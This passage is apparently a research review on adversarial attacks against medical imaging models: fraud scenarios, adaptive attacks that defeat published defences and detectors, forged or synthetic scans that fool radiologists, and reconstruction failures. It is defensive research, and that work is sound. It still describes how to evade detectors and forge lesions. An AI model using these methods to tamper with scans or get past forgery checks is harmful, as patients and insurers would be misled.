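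Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, are more concerned about people who already handle the scans. They imagine a future in which American insurers pay for a procedure only if a model confirms the diagnosis. A dermatologist could then alter photographs of harmless moles until the model recommends surgery. An insurer could alter images of mild diabetic eye disease so that the model doesn't recommend an operation, to avoid paying for it. A drug company could alter the scans in a clinical trial so that tumours seem to shrink. Levy and colleagues add patients who exaggerate a fracture to get treated sooner, and blackmailers who tamper with an unknown number of scans and demand money to undo it.

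A cheat could also submit another patient's scan, which takes no technical skill. Finlayson and colleagues argue that insurers could catch this, because retinas, chests and skin are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, and software could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones. Small pixel changes to the patient's own scan leave these features intact. Cheats could also choose only borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree, so that a human reviewer would find nothing odd.

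To show that such attacks were technically feasible, Finlayson and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks, one to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in skin photographs. The table shows their accuracy under several attacks. In the patch attacks, the researchers placed visible squares anywhere on the image.

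| Test | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small pixel changes, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small pixel changes, transfer attack | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer attack | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch showing a real image of the wrong class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

None of the networks had a defence, so the zeros in the white-box row are unsurprising. The patch results matter because one patch works on many images, so an eye doctor could fix it to the camera lens and corrupt the scan before any software could protect the file.

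### Five medical defences under adaptive attack

By 2021, researchers had published many defences for medical models. Levy and colleagues rebuilt five from well-known conferences. They first repeated the attacks the developers had used and obtained similar results. Then they designed an adaptive attack for each defence, keeping the pixel changes within the developers' limits.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for tasks where a model sorts images into classes. For the two outlining tasks, it gives the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

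| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM (detector) | Chest X-rays | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble of networks | Lung CT slices | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| GMM (detector and adversarial training) | Chest X-rays | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM (detector and adversarial training) | Retinal scans | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
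| RBF (extra network layers) | Chest X-rays | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |
| RBF (extra network layers) | Brain MRI, outlines | 82.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF (extra network layers) | Skin photographs, outlines | 77.6 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The MGM detector looks at the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Its developers assumed that these numbers follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for clean scans and that an attack would push them into an unlikely region. If h stands for the numbers produced by one scan, μ for their average over clean scans and Σ for how they vary together, the detector calculates

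log-likelihood = constant − ½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

and flags the scan if the result is too low. The obvious way to attack the classifier and the detector together is to add this value to the loss. Levy and colleagues tried this, but the calculation was numerically unstable. They replaced it with ‖h − μ‖², the plain squared distance from the average. Both formulas are at their best when h equals μ, so moving towards the average eventually satisfies the real detector too. The trick resembles BPDA's use of a simpler substitute.

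The ensemble defence averages the predictions of several networks, which its developers had also trained on adversarial examples. The idea is that an attacker would struggle to fool them all at once. Levy and colleagues computed the gradient for each network separately and averaged the directions:

x′ = x + ε · (1/N) · Σ sign(∇ₓLᵢ(x, y)), summed over the N networks.

For example, if raising a pixel's value worsens the predictions of two of three networks and improves those of the third, the step raises the value by a third of ε. One such step reduced accuracy to zero, although even many weak defences can withstand a single step.

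The GMM and RBF defences held up slightly better because their gradients were harder to compute, but their remaining accuracy is still useless in practice. The RBF model scored 22.9% on chest X-rays, where it had only two answers to choose from and random guessing would give 50%. The results under the original attacks already contained a warning sign, because the defended model's outlines on skin photographs scored higher under attack (83.3) than on clean images (77.6).

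Some of these results apply to the published defences less directly than the table suggests. Levy and colleagues replaced the ensemble's original networks with a ResNet20 because the originals performed poorly on the public CT images they used. They also couldn't obtain the code for the RBF defence, and used a ResNet34 after their own version of the original network did badly on clean images. The tests show that the ideas behind both defences fail on the substitute networks. It seems unlikely that the original networks would have made them work, but nobody can be sure without the developers' models.

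The denoiser's developers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge. Levy and colleagues define such an attacker as one who knows the training data but nothing about the model. They attacked copies that they had trained themselves and transferred the altered images to the target, but every copy contained the same denoiser, so their attacker knew more than this definition allows. The 3% result shows that the defence fails once its design is public, which is the condition under which Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences. An attacker who did not know about the denoiser might have done less damage.

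### What makes a transfer attack succeed

Levy and colleagues argue that a determined attacker can buy a medical product and extract the model from it. Bortsova and colleagues consider a less capable attacker more realistic, one who can't query the model and has to develop the attack on a substitute, which is known as a transfer attack. Finlayson and colleagues had tested transfer attacks using substitutes with the same design, training images and pre-training as the target, which are about the most favourable conditions for the attacker. Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time.

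The researchers used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue, with two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks were pre-trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and others started from random values. The researchers limited each pixel change to 1% of the range from black to white, the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image.

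The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over two attacks and both designs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 0 means the model scores every healthy image higher than every diseased one.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
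| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pre-training, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pre-trained, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pre-trained, same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Neither pre-trained, different designs and training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

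Pre-training made retinal and chest models much easier to attack using a substitute model, probably because networks pre-trained on the same everyday photographs keep some of the same features. The effect was largest for retinal photographs, where pre-training also most improved accuracy on unaltered images. For lymph node images, pre-training did not improve accuracy and made these attacks weaker.

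The attacker also does worse without access to the training images. Bortsova and colleagues simulated this by splitting each dataset in half and training the target on one half and the substitute on the other. Both halves came from the same source, so a real attacker's images would probably differ more from a hospital's private archive. But an attacker may not need any medical images. According to *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, everyday photographs are enough to compute a single pattern that fools a pre-trained medical model on many different scans.

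Keeping training data private doesn't always protect a model from attack. Bortsova and colleagues trained retinal models on only about 4,000 images and attacked them using substitute models trained on a separate set ten times as large. Without pre-training, the target's AUC barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but the model was of little use even before the attack. With pre-training, the target performed well until the attack reduced its AUC from 0.88 to 0.13.

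Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep their designs secret and, where accuracy doesn't suffer much, to avoid pre-training and standard networks. The retinal models would lose accuracy, since dropping pre-training lowered their AUC on clean images from 0.94 to 0.86. That loss would affect every patient in exchange for some protection against an attack that may never happen. Secrecy has a smaller downside, but it lasts only until someone leaks or extracts the model. The study tested plain transfer attacks on undefended models, not adaptive attacks.

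### Why a chest X-ray is hard to score

These scores all assume that each image has one correct answer. A chest X-ray often shows several diseases at once, and radiologists disagree about which ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 earlier papers on attacks against chest X-ray models. Each used only one dataset, and nine reduced the task to a choice between two answers. Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models that each score 18 findings, using images from the public NIH, CheXpert and PadChest collections.

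They propose a measure called k-robust accuracy, which is the fraction of the attacked model's k highest-ranked findings that are also in the top k of the reference labels. For example, an X-ray might show infiltration, a nodule and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). If the attacked model's top three are infiltration, a nodule and pneumothorax (air around the lung), its score for k = 3 is two thirds.

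Which model does better depends on k. On NIH images with pixel changes of at most 1/255, the model trained on NIH data kept 13.8% for k = 1, and the model trained on PadChest kept 8.3%. For k = 3 the order reversed, with 21.4% for the NIH model and 34.9% for the PadChest model. Guessing among 18 findings would give about 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3, so neither model did well in absolute terms.

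When an X-ray shows only one disease, a model can gain or lose points on this measure by chance, because nothing determines which findings belong second and third on the correct list. The labels are also uncertain. For two of the three collections, software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and CheXpert marks some findings as "uncertain". If a model changes its answer on such an image, both answers may be defensible.

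The attack also seems to have been too weak. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the score for k = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. With a sound attack, a larger limit cannot raise the score. They suspect that 25 steps of PGD were not enough. They conclude that some chest X-ray models resist attack far better than earlier papers claimed, but a stronger search might remove much of that advantage.

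Errors also differ in how harmful they are. Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment may not matter, whereas missing a collapsed lung can kill. To account for this, Ghamizi and colleagues counted how often pairs of findings occur together in the NIH data. Infiltration, for example, often accompanies atelectasis but rarely pneumothorax. They steered the attack towards findings that almost never accompany the model's original answer and measured how much weight the model put on them. This measure of risk did not track the usual error measures, so a developer who watches only accuracy could miss the risk.

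The steered attack also lowered ordinary accuracy more. The NIH model's score for k = 1 was 2.7% under this attack, compared with 13.8% under the earlier one, which accepted any wrong answer. This is further evidence that the earlier attack missed many failures. But how rarely two diseases occur together is a poor measure of the harm from confusing them, since diseases that rarely co-occur can still need the same treatment. A panel of clinicians could rate the harm of each confusion, and the same attack could then target the most harmful ones.

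### The weakest hospital and the weakest patient group

Many hospitals may end up using a model that was approved on one hospital's patients. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six models of the same design on images from each of the three collections. The table gives the k = 1 scores, with the average and the lowest score added.

| Model's training data | NIH images | CheXpert images | PadChest images | Average | Lowest |
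|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 34.4% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 5.7% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest together | 4.8% | 5.6% | 8.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |

The NIH model has the best average, but the PadChest model does best when each model is judged by its worst collection. A company selling to one hospital would care about the score for that hospital, while one selling everywhere should probably care about the lowest score. Models were not reliably more robust on images from the collection they were trained on. Training on all three collections together did not improve robustness either, although developers often expect more varied data to help.

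All of these images carried adversarial changes, so the table doesn't show how the models perform at a new hospital without an attack. A search for natural failures needs a different set of perturbations. For skin photographs, these could include changes in rotation, lighting and camera make, and for X-rays, changes in exposure and the patient's position. For some of these tests, the tester doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis. A photograph of a mole shows the same mole after a quarter turn, so if the model's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A tester can try many angles for each photograph and count it as a failure if any of them changes the answer.

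As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of their adversarial patterns, which keeps the changes the same size but destroys their arrangement. The resulting noise is a small example of a natural disturbance. At the strength used in the main experiments, it had almost no effect on any of the models. At three times that strength, the noise from one of the two attacks lowered the retinal models' AUC from 0.86 to 0.73 but left the lymph node models at 0.87. Camera noise could therefore harm one kind of medical model and not affect another, even though both are vulnerable to attack.

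Editing an image can't move a patient into a different group, so testers have to measure the model's error rate separately in each group. The highest of these rates is the natural equivalent of a worst case, but it can be high by chance. If a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 20 groups, and the test set contains 50 patients from each, there is a 70% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 18% or more. Testers who find a group with a high error rate should therefore test the model on new patients from that group before concluding that it is less accurate for them.

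### Lesions that someone has added or removed

An attacker can edit the medical content of a scan instead of adding subtle noise. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) did this with mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The GAN learned to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from others.

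Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic model correctly identified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. After the edits, it changed its answer on 42 of those 44 cancer images and 209 of those 319 negative images, or 69.1% of the images it had first classified correctly. Its AUC was 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the edited ones when scored against the diagnosis that each edit was meant to suggest. The edited images therefore seem to have looked more typical of cancer or of healthy tissue than the real ones.

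If someone erases a tumour from a mammogram and the model reports no tumour, it is debatable whether the model has failed, because it has described the image correctly but is wrong about the patient. A better model would make the same mistake, and so would a careful radiologist. Training against pixel attacks can't solve this, because the edited file no longer contains the information. The hospital has to protect the file or detect the edit.

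Such edits used to require training a special network, but this is becoming unnecessary. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors controlled by written instructions can now convincingly implant or remove lesions in real scans. They built a large collection of these forgeries, covering 19 diseases, and used it to develop a detector that marks and explains suspicious areas. They report that it detects forgeries better than earlier methods. An attacker with access to the detector could keep revising an edit until the detector misses it, so the detector also needs an adaptive test.

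### What radiologists notice

A radiologist who looks at the scan can protect against some attacks better than others. Zhou and colleagues argue that subtle pixel noise may be easy for an expert to catch, because the image still looks healthy while the model reports cancer. This protection requires a clinician to read the scan, but in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced the first approval of an image-reading program that diagnoses without a clinician.

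Edited content is much harder to notice. For *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), three radiologists each diagnosed 80 complete lung CT scans without knowing that the researchers had manipulated some of them. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an inserted tumour and gave a clean result for 94% of those with a tumour removed. After the researchers explained the attack and showed them 20 more scans, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the insertions and 87% of the removals. The warning probably helped less with removals because a removed tumour leaves a suspicious reader only normal-looking tissue to examine. In the first round, a lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been manipulated.

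The second pair of figures is rough because it comes from only three radiologists and 20 scans, but the first pair is so close to 100% that a larger study would be unlikely to change the conclusion. Reading conditions don't explain the results either, since the radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan.

Zhou and colleagues showed five breast radiologists 436 mammograms, half of them edited, and asked whether each was real. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and edited images and judged a new set.

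| Reader's experience | Edited images caught, before training | Real images recognised, before | Edited images caught, after training | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years caught more edited images after training but also rejected half of the real ones, so she had become more suspicious without getting better at telling real images from edited ones. The least experienced reader got worse. Zhou and colleagues gave the readers no guidance beyond the pairs of images, and better teaching might achieve more.

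Even the best reader would struggle in a real clinic, because almost all scans there are genuine. Suppose one scan in 10,000 has been edited. A reader who catches 71% of edited images and wrongly rejects 6% of real ones would raise about 600 false alarms in looking for that one scan, more than any department could investigate. The mammograms in this study were also smaller than the originals, and two of the readers found edits harder to spot at the higher of the two resolutions tested.

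### Images that are fake from edge to edge

Several newer studies test whether radiologists can recognise images that a program has generated from scratch. This matters more for fraud, where someone submits a picture of an injury that never happened, than for tampering inside a hospital. Zhou and colleagues point out that a hospital radiologist can compare a completely new image with the patient's earlier scans and notes.

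The largest reader panel was in a 2026 study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues, published in *Radiology*. It had 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?* (2026). They read 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Some of the fakes came from ChatGPT and the rest from RoentGen, an open-source generator of chest X-rays. Before the researchers revealed the purpose of the study, only seven of the 17 noticed that some images were synthetic. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that once they knew, they correctly classified 75% of the images in the ChatGPT set and 70% in the RoentGen set; guessing would have given about 50%.

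JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, and that more experienced radiologists were no better at spotting the fakes. A fraudster would want fakes to be diagnosed like real X-rays, but the study did not measure whether any patient's care or any insurance decision would have changed.

Other results vary with the generator. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 86% of real chest X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, and voting as a group raised their accuracy to 96.7%. The researchers concluded that generators could not yet produce highly realistic X-rays. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated brain images on a scale from fake to real, and real images scored only slightly higher than generated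 ones. The group vote suggests that different readers notice different flaws, so a second opinion may help more than a more experienced reader, provided the flaw is visible to someone.

Tordjman's team also gave the ChatGPT set to four general-purpose vision-language models, which process images and text, and asked them whether each X-ray was real. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The two best models did better than the average radiologist, although GPT-4o had the advantage of judging images from its own system. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

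Nobody altered the fakes to get past the models, so this was not an adaptive test. ReachMD lists some clues that the images were fake, such as overly symmetrical bodies, uniform noise and smooth bone surfaces. A forger can read that list and remove those flaws, or generate many versions and submit one that the detector accepts. If a detector catches 85% of fakes and its mistakes on different versions are independent, a forger who can test each version on the detector would need fewer than seven attempts on average to find one that passes.

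## How far can worst-case errors distort a reconstructed scan?

The attacks on diagnostic models all started from a finished scan. In MRI and CT, a computer calculates the image from the scanner's measurements, a step called reconstruction. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body at many angles. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which are wave patterns that add up to the image. If reconstruction goes wrong, the radiologist and any diagnostic model both receive the wrong image, usually without a correct one for comparison.

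Taking fewer measurements makes an MRI scan faster and lowers the radiation dose of a CT scan. Neural networks can produce sharp images from this incomplete data. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that this makes brain MRI four to ten times as fast as normal. The network has to fill in what the scanner didn't measure, using what it learned from other patients' scans.

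### Why different images can fit the same data

The usual model of a scan is

y = Ax + e,

where x is the true image as a list of N pixel values, A is a matrix that describes the scanner, e is noise, and y is the list of m measurements. If m is smaller than N, the image can change in some directions without any effect on the measurements. For any such change v, Av = 0, so x and x + v produce the same data.

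Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner records only their sum. Healthy tissue looks like (0.5, 0.5) and a lesion looks like (0.8, 0.2). Both give a measurement of 1, so any reconstruction method has to return the same image for both patients. Returning the healthy image would erase the lesion, and returning the lesion image would show a false lesion in the healthy patient. A network will return whatever best matches its training images.

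The method could also return the midpoint, (0.65, 0.35), which is 0.21 from both true images. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the two images are 0.42 apart. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that any method's worst-case error is at least half the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the same data. This limit also applies to diffusion models, since a better network can't recover information that the scanner never recorded.

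Now suppose the scanner also records the difference between the two pixels, but at only 0.01 times its true value. This second measurement is 0 for the healthy patient and 0.006 for the patient with the lesion. A network trained on noiseless data can learn to tell the two patients apart perfectly, but a measurement error of 0.006 can then make a lesion appear in the healthy patient's scan. A network that ignores such small differences is stable, but it misses the real lesion. Iagaru and colleagues also prove a version of this trade-off, showing that a method that is too stable will get some small details wrong.

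### Searching for the worst change

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2020, searched for small changes to an image that greatly alter its reconstruction. If f is the reconstruction method and r is the change, one version of their search is to

maximise ½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖².

As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, λ weights the size of the change, and the search follows the gradient. A tester can also change the measurements instead of the image. In the two-pixel example, a measurement error of 0.006 makes a lesion appear, while a tester who could only change the image would have to draw in the whole lesion.

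Antun and colleagues tested six networks in three ways. They searched for tiny harmful changes, added small symbols and letters to see whether they survived reconstruction, and gave networks more measurements than they had been trained for. A dash means they reported no result or the test could not be run on that network.

| Network | Training images | Tiny changes | Added symbols | More measurements |
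|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Severe distortion | Kept | – |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe distortion | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe distortion | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | Medical CT | Moderate distortion | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | Drawings of ellipses | – | Lost | Worse image |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |

A network that passes one test can fail another. Deep MRI preserved symbols it had never seen in training, but an invisible change to the image produced false features that a doctor might well believe. Smaller changes may be more dangerous than larger ones, which ruined the image so obviously that a doctor would reject it. AUTOMAP normally preserved a small heart symbol added to a brain scan, but the heart faded and then vanished as the disturbance grew. Ell 50's failure to reproduce letters is less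 worrying because it was trained only on ellipses.

### Attacking the classical methods too

Before neural networks, engineers filled in missing data with general rules about what images look like. Total-variation (TV) minimisation, for example, finds the image that fits the data with the least change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Antun and colleagues ran their altered inputs through classical methods, found little effect, and concluded that the instability came from deep learning.

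But they had designed those inputs to fool the networks. For the classical methods, this was only a transfer attack. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, therefore attacked both kinds of method directly. They searched for the measurement error e that solves

maximise ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖, provided that ‖e‖ ≤ η,

where η is the largest error allowed. TV minimisation has no simple formula to differentiate, so they wrote out the steps of the algorithm that solves it and computed the gradient through all of them. They trained more than 25 networks and, in every setting they tried, found some that were at least as robust as TV minimisation. On real knee scans, large searched errors made the networks add tiny vessel-like structures in the outer fat, but left the medically important centre largely intact. TV minimisation already blurred the image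 badly at that level.

In one test with drawings of ellipses, the attack made a network produce false ellipses. When Genzel and colleagues gave the same altered measurements to TV minimisation, the same false ellipses appeared. The attack had in effect added false objects to the data, so both methods were reconstructing what was in the measurements. The edited mammograms posed the same problem.

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, also designed a separate attack for each method. They used ten knee scans with a quarter of the usual measurements to compare two trained networks (U-net and VarNet), a classical method, and an untrained network. An untrained network starts from random values and is fitted to one scan, without learning from other patients. Every method was vulnerable to the attack designed for it. The attack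 designed for U-net had only a mild effect on the classical method, and vice versa, which explains why Antun and colleagues found the classical methods robust.

Darestani and colleagues and Genzel and colleagues both found that learned methods were not clearly more fragile than classical ones, although the first group calls all the methods vulnerable and the second calls its networks robust. Neither study can prove which methods are more robust, because a search may find the worst error for one method and miss it for another. Genzel and colleagues did show that their attack could expose instability, by testing it on an unstable network.

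That unstable network was trained on noiseless data. It reconstructed images of handwritten digits well until the measurement error found by the search reached about 15% of the size of the measurements. At that point, the error in its images rose sharply. An otherwise identical network trained with random noise did not fail this way. Genzel and colleagues suspect that a lack of training noise explains some of the failures Antun and colleagues found. It can't explain all of them, because AUTOMAP was trained with noise and still failed, although it may have needed more noise.

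The scanner's settings also matter. Genzel and colleagues found that both kinds of method did worse when the scanner skipped parallel lines of data than when it measured along lines spreading out from the centre, even though skipping parallel lines kept more of the data (23% versus 17%). Testing a network's safety with one pattern may therefore reveal little about its safety on a scanner with different settings.

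### Adding a chosen false detail

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, regard the dispute as unsettled. Instead of looking for the largest possible error, they tried to make U-net and VarNet draw a short white line in the middle of knee and brain scans. If F is the network, z the measurements, δ the change, t the image with the line and M the area of the line, their search is to

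minimise (average squared difference between F(z + δ) and t inside M) + (average squared difference between F(z + δ) and F(z) outside M).

The changes were almost invisible in a simple reconstruction without a network, but they noticeably altered the networks' images. On brain scans, structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, fell to an average of 0.68 for U-net but only to 0.98 for VarNet. The damage often spread far beyond the line, and some of it looked like brain folds that didn't exist.

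Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could cause worst-case errors. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they found every harmful change by searching for it and did not test random noise of the same size. Genzel and colleagues made that comparison on knee scans and found that random noise did not harm the networks the way errors found by search did.

The team also tried to detect the false details by comparing each network's image with a TV reconstruction of the same data. The standard similarity scores were almost the same with and without an attack, so the team could not use them to tell which images were wrong. The team had made no effort to keep those scores unchanged, so the detector failed even without an adaptive attack.

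### Invented and missing detail without an attacker

Reconstruction errors also occur in normal use. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of faster brain scans reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product. Image quality was as good as or better than with standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. In two patients, the artefacts looked like possible disease in the temporal lobes, but other images from the same examinations ruled out lesions there. A buyer who looked only at the overall quality ratings would have missed these artefacts. The 84.8% is not a rate of false diagnoses, and some of the artefacts may come from the faster scan rather than the network.

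Missing details may be a bigger problem than invented ones. *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) examined methods that sharpen coarse brain scans, a task similar to reconstruction. In scans of 29 people with 2,597 lesions marked by hand, the methods mostly erased small real lesions and rarely invented new ones. Learned methods erased fewer small lesions than simple interpolation, an older technique. One learned method, INR, added few false lesions but made the real ones look larger, raising the total lesion volume to 54% above the manual measurement.

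Diffusion models can generate very realistic images, so their mistakes might be especially hard to notice. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), readers compared diffusion-based reconstructions of newborns' scans with fully measured ones. The model rarely removed structures, but it added slight ones in a small percentage of cases. This is encouraging, but the researchers simulated the faster scans by deleting data from complete ones and did not compare diagnoses. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) presents a method that uses a diffusion model to improve low-quality scans while keeping the result close to the measured data. DynamicDPS produced no visible false details in the two real scans shown, but two scans are far too few to estimate how often such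 details occur.

Iagaru and colleagues suggest how a radiologist can check a particular detail if A is known. The radiologist takes a detail such as a cyst from another scan, removes the part the scanner would have detected, and adds the rest to the reconstruction. If the result looks realistic and clearly shows a cyst, the data can't rule one out. If it looks unnatural, the scanner would probably have detected a real cyst. The same check works for removing a detail. In the two-pixel example with only the sum recorded, the scanner detects no part of the lesion, so the check would correctly show that the healthy-looking image might be wrong.

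Developers need images with known mistakes to test whether automatic detectors find them. *HalluGen* (2025) uses a diffusion model to create such images by adding false patches to 1,450 MRI slices. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) presents a detector that marks suspicious patches. A medical officer helped review the marked patches in four MRI test images, and nearly all the patches contained some anomaly. This suggests that the detector raised few false alarms in those images, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the detector missed.

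### Pixel error and diagnostic harm

Developers most often judge reconstructions by SSIM or by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE),

where "peak" is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the squared error averaged over the whole image. Mai and colleagues calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 mm³ from a brain scan would change the PSNR by only about 0.03 decibels. This corresponds to a rise of 0.7% in the MSE, so a network could erase the stroke and still get a better score than a rival by removing slightly more noise elsewhere.

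Measuring the error only in the diseased area avoids this dilution. Darestani and colleagues did this on 22 knee images with known abnormalities. VarNet reproduced the abnormal areas best and the classical method worst, the same order as for overall image quality. That counts against the idea that networks that produce better-looking images are generally worse at small details. But this measure is still a pixel error, and a low average doesn't guarantee that a surgeon could see every tear. In an earlier competition on knee scans, all the networks in one published example missed a torn meniscus.

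Counting lost and added lesions, as the white-matter study did, comes closer to measuring harm, although that study relied on software to find the lesions. Asking readers about missing structures or artefacts comes closer still. The most direct test is whether doctors make different diagnoses from the reconstructed images, but none of the worst-case searches described here tested this. Genzel and colleagues ran a small automated version with handwritten digits. They found errors that made a classifier misread a 9 that a person could still easily recognise, whether TV minimisation or a network had reconstructed the image. A stable reconstruction therefore doesn't protect a diagnostic model that uses it from such errors.

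Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 brain MRI studies, of which only 18 reported both a standard image score and an assessment by readers on the same data. Only 11.3% of the studies of generative methods involved readers, although 39% were associated with false details. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers took them from titles, abstracts and index terms. Readers also disagree with one another. In a 2020 reconstruction competition, agreement between radiologists was only 0.457 and 0.386, where 1 means identical rankings. A reader study therefore needs several radiologists and a specific diagnostic question. It also needs suitable scans, but Mai and colleagues found no named dataset that covers acute stroke or bleeding in the brain.

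## Do defences and proofs hold up?

Most of the defences described so far failed once someone designed an attack for them. Adversarial training and mathematical proofs have held up better, but both apply only to the input changes the developer planned for, and both reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other protections secure the system around the model without changing the model itself, for example with a second sensor or a digital signature on a scan.

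### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the average loss small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst-case loss. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, write the problem as

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

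where θ stands for the weights and δ for the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice the developer alternates between them. For each batch of training images, a few steps of PGD find damaging changes to the current model, and an ordinary training step then reduces the loss on the altered images. With ten PGD steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, because every step needs its own gradient.

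*Auto-ART* credits this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 model is still on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The table shows some of the leaderboard's April 2026 scores for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the best known attack |
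|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Neural ODE defence (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Current leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

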